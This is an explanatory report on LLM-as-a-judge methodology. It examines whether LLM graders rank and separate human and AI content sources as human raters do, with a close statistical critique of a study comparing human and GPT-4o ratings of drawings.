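# Do LLM graders tell content sources apart as human raters do, and how can this be tested?

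## What would it mean for an LLM grader to tell sources apart as people do?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs, and many current LLMs accept images as well as text. An LLM grader is an LLM prompted to score works or choose between them. Computer scientists usually call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of the practice, listed the model's ability to explain its scores as one advantage. The study also described biases towards answers in a particular position, long answers and the model's own answers.

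Researchers now use LLM graders to compare content sources, the categories of makers that works come from, such as professional artists, amateurs or an AI system. To find out whether AI stories are as good as human ones, for example, a team has stories of both kinds scored and compares the averages. This is slow with human raters. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark that compares the work of human professionals with that of AI models, experts needed more than an hour on average for each comparison. An experimental automated grader was faster and cheaper. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

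Some teams check an LLM grader against human raters before relying on it. *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025) compared creativity ratings from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the average ratings of human annotators, and chose Claude as the judge because its ratings were closer to the human averages.

Whether a study finds a difference between human and AI work can depend on whether people or an LLM rate it. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), human evaluators found human and AI stories about equally good on most of eleven dimensions, while the LLM grader clearly favoured the AI stories. By contrast, in *Stable Diffusion Models Reveal a Persisting Human–AI Gap in Visual Creativity* (Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o had no examples to guide it, and its ratings of a set of drawings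 differed less by source than people's did.

### Scoring one work or choosing between two

LLM graders work in two settings, which *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) calls direct assessment and pairwise comparison. In direct assessment, or pointwise scoring, the prompt contains one work, a question and a scale, and the model returns a number. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that rates, from 1 to 5, how plausibly a reply belongs to a conversation. To score a source, the researcher averages the scores of all its works.

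In pairwise comparison, the model is given two works and picks the better one, or sometimes declares a tie. The researcher counts how often each source wins. Because a model may favour whichever work comes first, careful researchers run every pair twice, once in each order. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, did this and counted a win only when the model picked the same text both times.

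Direct comparisons and separate scores provide different information. A win rate of 70% shows which source comes out ahead and how often, but it doesn't show the margin in points or whether the grader is strict or generous. Scores show all of this, but they produce many ties. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge the same 7,000 pairs of answers both ways. When the model scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, the two scores were identical in 59.8% of pairs. When it compared the answers directly, it declared a tie in only 3.9%. Where the separate scores tied but the reference labels favoured one answer, the direct comparison picked that answer 78.5% of the time. Equal scores are therefore weak evidence that a model cannot distinguish two works.

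### Guessing the maker and rating the work

"Telling sources apart" can mean identifying them or rating their work differently. In a detection task, someone guesses whether a person or a machine wrote a poem, and the share of correct guesses measures success. In a blind rating task, someone scores the poem's quality without any information about its author, and the researcher later sorts the scores by source and compares the means. The raters don't have to name a source or even know that there are several. The source gap is the difference between the mean scores that one rater type (lay people, experts, or a particular LLM grader) gives to two sources. Whether a model can replace people in a comparison of sources depends on these blind ratings and the gaps in them, not on its skill at detection.

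van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025), in *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, ran both tasks on the same material. They matched 50 lesser-known works by famous painters with 50 images in a similar style from the image generator DALL·E 2. One group of 127 people, who did not know where the images came from, picked the image they liked more in each pair. A separate group of 137 picked the one that a computer had made. The first group chose the AI image more often than chance would predict, and the second group detected it more often than chance, though by a smaller margin. The two results were related, since the AI images that people liked most also tended to be the easiest to detect.

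People can rate human and AI poems differently without being able to tell which is which. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (Porter and Machery, 2024), non-expert readers correctly identified whether a human or an AI wrote a poem 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Readers still rated the AI poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Weak detection is common. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies of text, images and voices. In 17 of them, the researchers doubted that people did better than chance, and in six they concluded that people did do better.

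The poetry study also shows why the ratings have to be blind. According to Nature Asia, 696 participants rated poems on 14 characteristics. Those who believed that an AI had written the poems rated them lower on 13 characteristics than those who believed that a person had, whoever the real author was. Participants who were told nothing about authorship preferred the AI poems. A study with visible labels would have mixed the negative effect of the AI label with the positive effect of the poems themselves. A model's prompt should likewise not reveal the source through a caption or a file name. Even then, the work itself may carry traces of its maker, as the detection results of van Hees and colleagues show.

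### Level, order, spread and item-level agreement

Psychologists faced a similar problem when they compared people's test profiles, where a profile is one person's scores on several scales. In *Some New Measures of Profile Dissimilarity*, Budescu (1980) traces the idea of splitting a profile into level, scatter and shape to Raymond Cattell's 1949 work. The same split can be applied to graders if we treat the mean scores that each rater type gives to the content sources as its profile.

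Level is how high a rater type scores overall, whatever the source; it is also called severity or leniency. With equal weight for each source, it is the average of the source means. Order is the ranking of the sources by their means. Spread is how far apart the rater type places the sources, and the simplest measure of it is the highest mean minus the lowest. Suppose that people and three graders score works from three sources on a scale from 1 to 7, with these invented means:

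| Rater type | Artists | Amateurs | AI system | Level | Spread | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | artists, amateurs, AI |
| Grader A | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | artists, amateurs, AI |
| Grader B | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4 | 0.4 | artists, amateurs, AI |
| Grader C | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 | AI, amateurs, artists |

Grader A scores everything one point higher than people do, so the gaps between sources stay the same. Grader B matches the human average and ranking, but its gap between artists and the AI system is only a fifth of the human one. Grader C matches the human average and spread but reverses the ranking. If telling sources apart as people do means ranking them in the same order with similar gaps, only grader A does it.

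A single measure of closeness can hide whether a grader tells sources apart as people do. Suppose grader A misses each human mean by 1 point, and grader B misses by 0.8, 0 and 0.8, an average of about 0.53. Judged by average error, grader B looks like the better substitute for people. Budescu notes more generally that the ordinary distance between two profiles depends on level, scatter and shape together, while a correlation ignores level and scatter.

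Actual LLM graders differ from people in each of these ways. Two studies found differences in level. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) compared LLM graders with teaching assistants on 56 student projects, using rubric items worth 100 points in total. GPT-6 Sol marked the projects 48.1 points lower on average than the teaching assistants did. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), the automated judge was 6.4 percentage points more lenient than people, though that figure comes from only ten assignments. A difference in level leaves a comparison of sources unaffected only if it is the same for every source. Alexander's comparison with teaching assistants covered only student work, so it doesn't show whether GPT-6 Sol would also mark work from other sources 48 points lower.

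An LLM grader can understate the differences between sources. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o graded three AI systems' answers to a Polish legal examination and gave them 85, 88 and 90 points, although the one with 85 was much worse than the other two. A grader can also rank sources in a different order than people do. Han and Kim give an example from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous AI systems. GPT-6 Luna's ranking of nine systems had a Kendall's tau of 0.17 with the ranking from human votes. Tau runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones, so 0.17 means that about 15 of the 36 pairs of systems were in the opposite order.

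Level, order and spread all describe averages, while item-level agreement is how closely two rater types agree about individual works, either within one source or across all of them. If people score two drawings by artists 6 and 4, and a grader scores them 4 and 6, both give the artists a mean of 5, but the grader disagrees with people about each drawing. In Alexander's comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest to the teaching assistants in level, at 6.3 points below them, but its marks had the lowest correlation with theirs, 0.46. Claude Opus 5.5 marked 41.2 points below them and had the highest correlation, 0.74.

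A grader can also rank sources much as people do despite poor agreement with them on single items. Han and Kim measured agreement on single verdicts with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two of their five judges reached only 0.27 and 0.30 but ranked the nine systems almost as the voters did, with a tau of 0.89, or about two of the 36 pairs in a different order. This can happen because disagreements that affect all sources equally tend to cancel out when averaged over many works, leaving any systematic bias towards one source. Some of the disagreement was probably also noise in the human votes, since each comparison had only one user's vote.

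### Which agreement each use requires

Someone who only wants to pick the better source needs the right order. Graders A and B would both rank the artists higher, although chance variation could more easily flip grader B's ranking because its gaps are small. Landesberg similarly points out that choosing the best of several answers to one question depends on their relative order, not on whether the scores are right in absolute terms.

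To report an effect size, meaning how much better one source is, researchers need a grader whose scores have the right spread. People rate the artists 2 points above the AI system, but a paper that relied on grader B would report a gap of 0.4. Researchers often divide such a gap by the standard deviation of scores within a source, so the result also depends on how much the grader compresses those scores. Suppose the human standard deviation is 1 point, which makes the human gap 2 standard deviations. If grader B's standard deviation is only 0.2 points, its gap is also 2 standard deviations, and the standardised effect is unchanged. If grader B's standard deviation is 1 point, the standardised effect falls to 0.4.

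If a grader is used with a pass mark, its scores need to be at the same level as people's. With a threshold of 4.5, the average amateur work fails when people score it and passes when grader A does. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* makes the same distinction for human raters, saying that systematic differences in how high they score matter little for picking the top and bottom of a ranking, but that selection by a fixed score requires absolute agreement. Matching the human level may not be enough, because grader B does so and would still fail the average artist, who gets 4.2.

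Feedback on a single work requires item-level agreement, meaning that the grader must agree with human raters on each work. Even if errors cancel out across a class, individual students can still receive the wrong mark. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) lists educational feedback and rubric-based grading among the uses that need well-calibrated scores for single works.

### Human ratings as the reference

All of these comparisons use human ratings as the reference, but those ratings are not necessarily correct about quality. Han and Kim found that two low-cost models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, agreed with Arena voters more closely than the larger Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did. They conclude that the cheaper models' preferences are closer to the voters', and state that this does not show their verdicts are more correct. Bavaresco and colleagues add that people and models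 may agree because similar biases affect both, so some tasks require checking the human annotators as well.

Porter and Machery suggest that non-expert poetry readers favoured the AI poems because they were simpler and easier to understand, and that these readers mistook the complexity of the human poems for incoherence. A grader that perfectly reproduced these readers' source gap would also reproduce their mistake. It would still be the right substitute in a study of what such readers like, but a poor one in a study of what poetry critics value. People also disagree with one another, so "as people do" is well defined only if a study specifies which people it means.

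## What happened when people and GPT-4o rated the same drawings?

Rondini and colleagues compared ratings from 255 people with ratings from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on a set of 1,000 drawings from four sources. The people and the model used the same scales, and neither were told who or what had made each drawing.

### The drawings and the raters

The human drawings came from the Test of Creative Imagery Abilities, which measures how well people can imagine pictures based on an abstract shape. The 27 visual artists had an art degree, were studying for one or had a professional portfolio. The 26 non-artists came from many other fields. Each participant was given 12 shapes, with 45 seconds to look at each one and up to two minutes to draw one of the ideas it prompted.

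The other drawings came from Stable Diffusion XL, a 2023 image generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step to match a text prompt. The team trained it further on the participants' drawings to imitate their style, and gave it the same abstract shapes. The prompts for the human-inspired AI drawings also contained an idea that a participant had listed, such as a whale or a camping tent, while the prompts for the self-guided AI drawings contained no such idea. The team then removed images with text or colour, which left 283 drawings by artists, 265 by non-artists, 230 human-inspired AI drawings and 222 self-guided ones.

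This is a demanding test because the drawings share a style, so a general preference for polished colour images over pencil sketches would have given a grader little help in telling the sources apart. In a side experiment on some of the drawings, the AI ones passed for human work.

Each person rated 120 drawings, with a balanced mix of sources, and each drawing received at least 30 human ratings. A rating consisted of five scores from 1 to 7, for liking, vividness, originality, aesthetics and curiosity. GPT-4o received the same instructions, plus a prompt to behave like a participant in an online study, and rated each drawing 30 times. The team then repeated this in a guided condition, where every request also included four example drawings, one from each source, each with one person's rating. The examples changed with every request. Altogether the study collected 90,600 ratings, 30,600 of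 them from people.

### How far each rater type separated the sources

The team combined the five scores into one creativity score. People rated the artists' drawings highest. In the fitted model, non-artists scored 0.35 lower than artists, human-inspired AI drawings 0.43 lower, and self-guided AI drawings 0.83 lower. The difference between non-artists and human-inspired drawings was not quite statistically significant (p = .052). The two AI sources differ only in whether the prompt contained a human idea, and the gap between them is nearly half the gap between the artists and the self-guided drawings.

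| | People | GPT-4o, unguided | GPT-4o, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of sources | artists, non-artists, human-inspired, self-guided | self-guided lowest, the rest close together | same as people |
| Effect of source, χ² on 3 degrees of freedom | 375.92 | 41.87 | 355.23 |
| Correlation with human scores | – | 0.13 to 0.44 | 0.57 to 0.68 |

The χ² values measure how much better a statistical model fits the scores when it allows the sources to have different means. They depend on how large and how consistent the gaps are, so 376 against 42 doesn't mean the human gaps were nine times as large.

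Unguided GPT-4o still rated the self-guided drawings significantly below the rest. Its ratings of human drawings as a group did not differ significantly from its ratings of AI drawings as a group (p = .15), and the highest-rated group depended on the scale. Human-inspired AI drawings scored highest for originality and curiosity, and non-artists' drawings scored highest for vividness. Artists' drawings lost their clear lead over non-artists' drawings as well as over AI drawings, so leniency towards AI images cannot fully explain the change. The authors write that GPT-4o rated both kinds of AI drawing about as high as human ones or higher, which overstates its ratings of the self-guided drawings.

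Computer Vision Center's *Human creativity still surpasses “creative” generative AI, according to recent research* (2026), a press release from one of the institutes behind the study, omits the result for GPT-4o without examples. Under the heading "Unanimity among evaluators", it describes a clear gradient from artists down to the unguided image model in the ratings of "a group of people and two AIs". That description fits the ratings from people and guided GPT-4o, but not those from GPT-4o without examples.

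### Agreement about individual drawings

The correlations measure agreement on individual drawings, across all 1,000. Unguided GPT-4o agreed only weakly with people, and the correlation was lowest for originality, at 0.13. Noise in the human scores cannot explain a correlation that low. Rondini and colleagues repeatedly split each drawing's human ratings into two random halves and compared the averages, and found reliabilities between 0.77 and 0.86 for the five scales.

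The article is inconsistent about which scale had the highest unguided correlation. The results section gives 0.44 for aesthetics, while the discussion puts vividness first, followed by liking and aesthetics. The significance tests in the discussion settle the matter. If aesthetics had a correlation of 0.44 and originality 0.13, a test over 1,000 drawings would give a Z of about 7.6, but the authors report 3.26. That value implies a correlation of about 0.27 for aesthetics. If the 0.44 belongs to vividness, the other reported tests put liking at about 0.31 and curiosity at about 0.19, which matches the order in the discussion. The label in the results section is therefore very likely a slip. (A smaller one concerns the number of human drawings before exclusions, which the article gives as 660 although its counts for the two groups add up to 636.)

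The slip matters because the authors base an explanation on the order of the scales. They suggest that GPT-4o agrees with people better about visible qualities such as vividness than about originality, which depends on context and expectations, because it learned mainly from images paired with descriptions. The guided results fit this explanation less well. With four rated examples in the prompt, originality rose to third place, ahead of curiosity and aesthetics, and its correlation increased to at least 0.57. Four examples can hardly have supplied the missing cultural background. They may instead have changed how the model weighed features it could already detect, or shown it which kinds of drawing people score low.

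### The interaction test and its six degrees of freedom

The team analysed all the ratings together to test whether the gaps between sources differed by rater type (the rater-by-source interaction). This test was needed because a significant gap in one set of ratings and a non-significant gap in another do not prove that the two gaps differ. The interaction was significant (χ² = 2,741.23, 6 degrees of freedom, p < .001).

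The 6 is the number of extra quantities the model estimates when the gaps between sources can differ by rater type. Four sources have three gaps from a baseline, such as the artists. All three rater types share these gaps unless the model includes an interaction, which adds three departures from the human gaps for unguided GPT-4o and three for guided GPT-4o, so the count is (4 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 6. The reported change in AIC, a measure of fit with a two-point penalty for every added quantity, confirms this count, since 2,741.23 − 12 gives the article's improvement of 2,729.23.

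This test covers both GPT-4o conditions at once, so it could be significant even if guided GPT-4o had matched people perfectly and only the unguided version had differed. In a November 2025 preprint, from before they added the guided condition, Rondini and colleagues compare people with unguided GPT-4o alone and report an interaction of χ² = 1,035.26 on 3 degrees of freedom ((4 − 1) × (2 − 1)). With tens of thousands of ratings, even small differences in gaps can reach significance, so the case for an important difference depends on the loss of the human order as well as on these tests.

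Before the task, the human raters filled in a questionnaire about how strongly they respond to art, and the team divided them into a high and a low group. The high group gave higher creativity scores overall, but the gaps between its scores for different sources did not differ significantly from the low group's (χ² = 1.51 on 3 degrees of freedom, p = .68). In this, the high group resembled grader A in the invented example above.

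### Why the averages looked the same

The team also ran a second analysis, with a different kind of regression and a recalculated creativity score, and found no main effect of rater type (p = .99), meaning no detectable difference in average scores between people and the two versions of GPT-4o. The interaction between rater type and source was still significant (p < .001). Comparing only the overall averages would have made GPT-4o look like a sound substitute for people, even though the gaps between sources differed between its ratings and theirs. The team warns that the similar averages "may be misleading" because human scores for a given source lay close together, while both versions of GPT-4o produced scores scattered over almost the whole range.

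However, the averages may not have been similar. In the preprint's first analysis, GPT-4o scored the drawings significantly higher than people did (χ² = 621.47 on 1 degree of freedom), but in its second analysis, the effect of rater type was not significant (p = .94). The published article also describes GPT-4o's scores as higher for every source, but later reports the p of .99.

The likely cause is how the team calculated the second creativity score. They used factor analysis, which treats the five scores as signs of one underlying quality, called a latent variable, and estimates its value for each rating. Because the three rater types used the five scales differently (a failure of measurement invariance), the team estimated the latent score separately for each type. A latent variable has no natural zero, so the software has to set one. The team used lavaan, a package for the statistics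 language R. Its documentation page *Meanstructures* says that lavaan sets the mean of a latent variable to zero by default. *Multiple groups* explains that lavaan fits the same model in every group but estimates its quantities separately in each, unless the user constrains some of them to be equal.

The software preserves a difference in level between groups only if the user requests it. Bretl (2019) asked on the package's user forum, *How do I compare group means on latent factors?* The methodologist Terrence Jorgensen replied that if the user requires the baseline values of the individual scales to be equal across groups, the software estimates the latent mean in every group but the first. The team ran the estimation separately for each rater type, which suggests that it did not set this requirement for its final scores, although the article doesn't specify the settings.

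In a hypothetical example, people give artists' drawings an average of 4 and an AI system's drawings 2, while an LLM grader gives them 5.1 and 4.9. The overall mean is 3 for people and 5 for the grader. If the software sets each rater type's mean to zero, the human scores become +1 and −1, and the grader's become +0.1 and −0.1. This removes the 2-point difference between the overall means but keeps the gap between sources, which is 2 points for people and 0.2 for the grader.

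If the team kept the default, the p-value near 1 for rater type results largely from the method and is not evidence that GPT-4o scored as strictly as people. The interaction is better supported, since it also appeared in the first analysis. Its size is harder to interpret because separate estimation can change the units of the scores as well as their zero point. The regression also required scores between 0 and 1, so the team must have rescaled them at some stage, which could have shifted their levels again.

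### Did the examples pass on the human order?

Guided GPT-4o reproduced the human order, and its correlations with human scores were far higher. But its prompt contained part of the answer. Each request included one drawing from every source with a human rating attached, so the model could see roughly how high people score. On average, the artist's drawing had the highest rating and the self-guided AI drawing the lowest. Single ratings are noisy, so the order will have differed in many requests. But each drawing went through 30 requests with fresh examples, and the average ratings across those examples would tend to follow the human order. The model could then have reproduced that order by giving low scores to anything that resembled the low-rated example.

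By a rough estimate from the published figures, differences between sources could account for about half of the correlation between human and guided GPT-4o scores. If the first analyses treated each drawing as a unit, as the later ones did, a χ² of 375.92 over 1,000 drawings means that source explains about 31% of the variation in the drawings' average human scores (1 − e^(−0.376) = 0.31). The same calculation gives about 30% for guided GPT-4o. If the two sets of source means line up perfectly, they contribute √0.31 × √0.30, or about 0.31, to the overall correlation, and the reported correlations run from 0.57 to 0.68. The rest of the correlation would come from agreement about drawings within the same source, so copying the order of the sources would not be enough to explain the guided result.

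The two explanations would be easier to separate if the team had run simple controls, such as shuffling the ratings among the four examples, taking all the examples from one source, or leaving one source out of the examples and checking where the model placed it. The article reports none of these. The guided condition is also of limited use for replacing human raters in a new comparison, because it needs human ratings of works from every source, and a researcher with enough of those can already estimate the human source gaps.

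In other analyses in the study, guided GPT-4o's ratings fell between those of people and the unguided version. When the team sorted all 90,600 ratings into two clusters by their pattern of scores, the first cluster contained about 68% of the human ratings, 55% of the guided ones and 18% of the unguided ones.

In the second regression, guided GPT-4o again ranked the sources in the same order as the human raters, but its confidence intervals were so wide that none of the differences between sources was significant. This is hard to reconcile with the first analysis, where source affected the guided scores almost as strongly as the human ones. The authors take the wide intervals as a sign of scattered scores, but a confidence interval describes uncertainty about an average, and 30,000 ratings should give a precise average even if they are scattered. The explanation may lie in how the regression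 handled repeated runs. It included a term for each individual rater, and the authors don't state whether the 30 runs counted as 30 raters or as one. If they counted as one, the model would have had only a single rater from which to estimate how severe such graders are, which would widen the intervals around every guided average. It would also have had little power to detect a difference in level, which is a second reason not to rely on the p of .99.

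### Newer graders and newer drawings

The findings apply to a 2024 grader and a 2023 image generator. As of early December 2026, no published study appeared to have used a 2026 model to rate the same drawings.

Orwig and Beaty (2026) ran the closest follow-up, *How LLMs See Creativity*, on different images. They had six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, rate creativity from 1 to 5 without any examples. The models rated 992 images that DALL-E 3 had made from people's prompts and 1,500 sketches that people had drawn from an incomplete shape. Correlations with human scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.68 for the AI images and from 0.29 to 0.68 for the sketches. Most were well above those of unguided GPT-4o.

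People and the models still ranked the two sources in opposite order. On average, people rated the sketches higher, at 2.95 compared with 2.39 for the AI images. Every model rated the AI images higher, by at least 0.48 points, with averages ranging from 2.67 to 3.63 for the AI images and from 1.79 to 2.19 for the sketches. Three of the models rated everything again after writing out their reasoning, but this did not bring their ratings meaningfully closer to people's.

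The follow-up is weaker evidence about source gaps than the Rondini study. Orwig and Beaty point out that the two sets differed in the type of image, the instructions and the way people had scored them. Three trained raters judged each AI image, while about 50 others judged each sketch, so the human averages of 2.39 and 2.95 do not come from one panel with one standard. The AI images were also polished, while the sketches were bare lines, and they suspect that the models marked the sketches down for their simplicity despite an instruction to judge the idea. In the Rondini study, Stable Diffusion had imitated the participants' style, which removed most of that contrast. The follow-up does show that the models could agree better with people about individual images, even within each source, and still not rank the sources in the same order as people did.

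The order in which people rank the sources may also be out of date. In *PainterBench*, Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026) had 14 multimodal models draw on a digital canvas through commands such as "draw a circle", looking at the result after each turn. Like the people in the earlier studies, the models had to build a drawing around a given shape. Human raters, who did not know which drawings came from machines, gave the models' drawings an average creativity of 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.41 for 300 drawings by people. Eleven of the 14 models beat the human average, and GPT-6 Astra did best. However, people found the models' drawings harder to recognise, with an average recognisability of 0.45, compared with 0.53 for the human drawings.

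The tasks differ in ways that could affect the order. The human drawings in PainterBench came from an older collection with other starting shapes, and the raters were told to judge the idea and disregard technical skill. Even so, the result limits how far the earlier ranking generalises. Rondini and colleagues measured how people rank one fine-tuned image generator against artists and non-artists. A current grader that ranks a current model's drawings above human ones may still agree with human judgement, and only new human ratings of the same drawings can settle whether it does.

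## Why are similar averages and good correlations not enough?

In one analysis of the drawing ratings, Rondini and colleagues found no difference between the overall average (grand mean) of people's ratings and that of GPT-4o's (p = .99), even though the two separated the sources differently. This can happen because errors in opposite directions cancel out when averaged.

In the invented example with three graders, grader B's errors for artists, amateurs and the AI system are −0.8, 0 and +0.8, and grader C's are −2, 0 and +2. Each set adds up to zero, so both graders match the human grand mean of 4, even though B shrinks the gaps between the sources and C reverses their order. If graders were judged only on their overall averages, B and C would pass and grader A would fail, although A is the only one that reproduces the human gaps.

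The cancellation also depends on the mix of works. If half the works came from artists and a quarter from each of the other sources, the human grand mean would be 4.25 and grader C's would be 3.75. Grader C would then look half a point too strict, although it scored every source as before.

The same cancellation occurs in real data. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), six AI models answered 413 business questions, and experts scored the answers from 1 to 5. Another model, DeepSeek v4-Pro, then scored the answers with the same rubric.

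| Source of the answers | Experts | LLM grader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | +0.40 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | +0.20 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | +0.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | −0.19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | −0.19 |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | −0.32 |
| Average | 3.65 | 3.65 | 0.00 |

The grader's average score matches the experts', both rank the sources in the same order, and their source means have a correlation of 0.99. But the gap between the best and worst models is 1.82 points for the grader and 1.10 for the experts, so a study that relied on this grader would overstate the gap by about 65%.

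### What a pooled correlation contains

Researchers often report a single correlation across works from all sources. This pooled correlation mixes agreement about individual works with agreement about sources.

The mixture can be calculated exactly. Covariance measures how far two sets of scores rise and fall together, and a correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. When works come from several sources, the pooled covariance is the sum of a within-source part (the average covariance inside the sources) and a between-source part (the covariance of the source means). With two equally large sources, each source mean lies half a gap from the grand mean, so the between-source part is the product of the human gap and the grader's gap, divided by four. If scores within each source have a standard deviation of 1 for both rater types, the pooled correlation is

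r = (w + hg/4) / √((1 + h²/4)(1 + g²/4))

where w is the correlation within each source, h is the human gap and g is the grader's gap.

Suppose that people rate artists 0.6 points above an AI system, while a grader rates them 0.6 points below it. Each source supplies half the works, and within each source both sets of scores have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.6. When the sources are pooled, the covariance is 0.6 − 0.09 = 0.51 and both variances are 1.09, so the correlation is about 0.47. It would be 0.63 if the grader had the correct gap of +0.6, and 0.57 if it had no gap. Reversing the sources therefore lowers the correlation by only 0.16, and a researcher could not detect the reversal from the 0.47 alone. Orwig and Beaty's image ratings resembled this case. Their models' ratings agreed with people's on individual images within each source but ranked the two sources in the opposite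 order.

Now suppose people and a grader both rate artists 2 points above the AI system, but their scores within each source are unrelated. The within-source covariance is 0, the between-source covariance is 2 × 2 / 4 = 1, and both variances are 2, so the pooled correlation is 0.5. A program that recognised the maker and added a fixed bonus for artists could do as well. This grader would compare sources correctly, but its feedback on single works would be useless. The grader with a correlation of 0.47 has the opposite strengths, although its correlation is nearly the same.

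The pooled correlation can even have the opposite sign from the correlation within each source. If the within-source correlation in the second example were −0.3, so that the grader tended to prefer the works people liked less, the pooled correlation would still be +0.35. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013) argue in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* that such reversals are most likely when researchers draw conclusions about subgroups from a whole population. In a simulation in *Comprehensive analysis of correlation coefficients estimated from pooling heterogeneous microarray data*, a paper on measurements of gene activity, the true correlation was zero in every group, but differences in group means alone produced pooled correlations from −0.56 to 0.48.

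In machine translation, measures have achieved a good pooled correlation with human scores without any discrimination within groups. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) compared 26 automatic measures of translation quality with human scores for English–German translations, grouped by source sentence, with many systems translating each sentence. Two of the measures were deliberately uninformative. One used only the original sentence and the other only a reference translation, so each gave every system's translation of a sentence the same score. Their pooled correlations with human scores were still 0.26 and 0.25, higher than the 0.15 of BLEU, a standard measure that does use the translation, because their scores reflected how hard each sentence was to translate. Both correlations fell to zero when calculated only from differences between translations of the same sentence.

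The researchers also added a constant to all the scores of one randomly chosen translation system. The pooled correlation and their own coefficient changed relatively little, which they counted as a strength. That makes sense for their purpose of judging single translations, but it is a weakness when comparing sources, because a constant bonus for one source is the error that needs to be found.

A wider range of quality raises the correlation too. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, compared two devices that measure how fast people can breathe out. The correlation was 0.88 among people with low readings and 0.90 among those with high readings, but 0.94 for everyone together. They point out that it would be absurd to conclude that the devices agree worse in each half than in the whole. Similarly, adding a source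 of plainly bad works to a study can raise an LLM grader's correlation with human raters even if it grades the other works exactly as before.

Published correlations are well within the range where a reversal could go unnoticed. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, found correlations of 0.40 to 0.94 between LLM graders and experts in 13 studies, with a median of 0.69. The formula above also gives 0.69 when the within-source correlation is 0.8 and the grader reverses a half-point gap between sources. A correlation of 0.69 therefore can't rule out a reversal, though this doesn't mean that the medical graders made one.

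### What each agreement coefficient ignores

Pearson's correlation, used so far, is unaffected by the level and scale of the scores. It equals 1 whenever one set of scores is a straight-line function of the other with a positive slope, so graders A and B both correlate perfectly with the human source means. Spearman's correlation replaces the scores with their ranks, so it also leaves out the size of every difference.

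The intraclass correlation (ICC) has several forms, and *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) explains how to choose between two definitions, consistency and absolute agreement. The consistency ICC measures how closely one rater's scores match the other's plus a constant, so a difference in level doesn't lower it but a compressed or stretched scale does. The absolute-agreement ICC measures how closely the scores themselves match, so differences in level lower it too. Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance on a scale with separate steps, and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. With squared weights, it has practically the same formula as the absolute-agreement ICC in large samples.

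None of these coefficients uses information about who made a work. The next table applies them to four hypothetical graders. People again rate artists 0.6 points above the AI system, and within each source, each grader's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with people's scores.

| Grader | Source gap | Pearson | ICC, consistency | ICC, absolute agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct gap and level | +0.6 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
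| Correct gap, one point stricter | +0.6 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| All differences halved | +0.3 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Gap reversed, correct grand mean | −0.6 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Even absolute agreement can be misleading when the goal is to compare sources. It is higher for the grader that reverses the sources (0.47) than for the one that reproduces the human gap but grades more strictly (0.43).

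Comparing the two ICCs does not solve the problem, because it detects only a difference in overall level between raters. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating several forms, because a consistency ICC larger than the absolute-agreement ICC reveals a systematic difference between raters. This works for the strict grader, which has a consistency ICC of 0.63 and an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.43. For the reversing grader, the two values are equal because its biases towards the two sources cancel in the grand mean, so their rule would indicate that there is no bias.

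Studies of LLM graders have begun to test for more than correlation. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models on 1,994 answers that people had also scored. Thirty-six reached a correlation of at least 0.80, but only 27 of those also passed a second test based on kappa, which can catch a grader that is consistently harsh or lenient. However, the second test pools answers written by four different models, so a grader could pass while slightly favouring one of the four.

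Percentage agreement is an even weaker test, because raters who both favour one verdict will often agree by chance. If two raters each pass 90% of works at random, they will agree on about 82% of them. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 LLM graders with human verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 33 to 41 percentage points lower than the share of exact matches.

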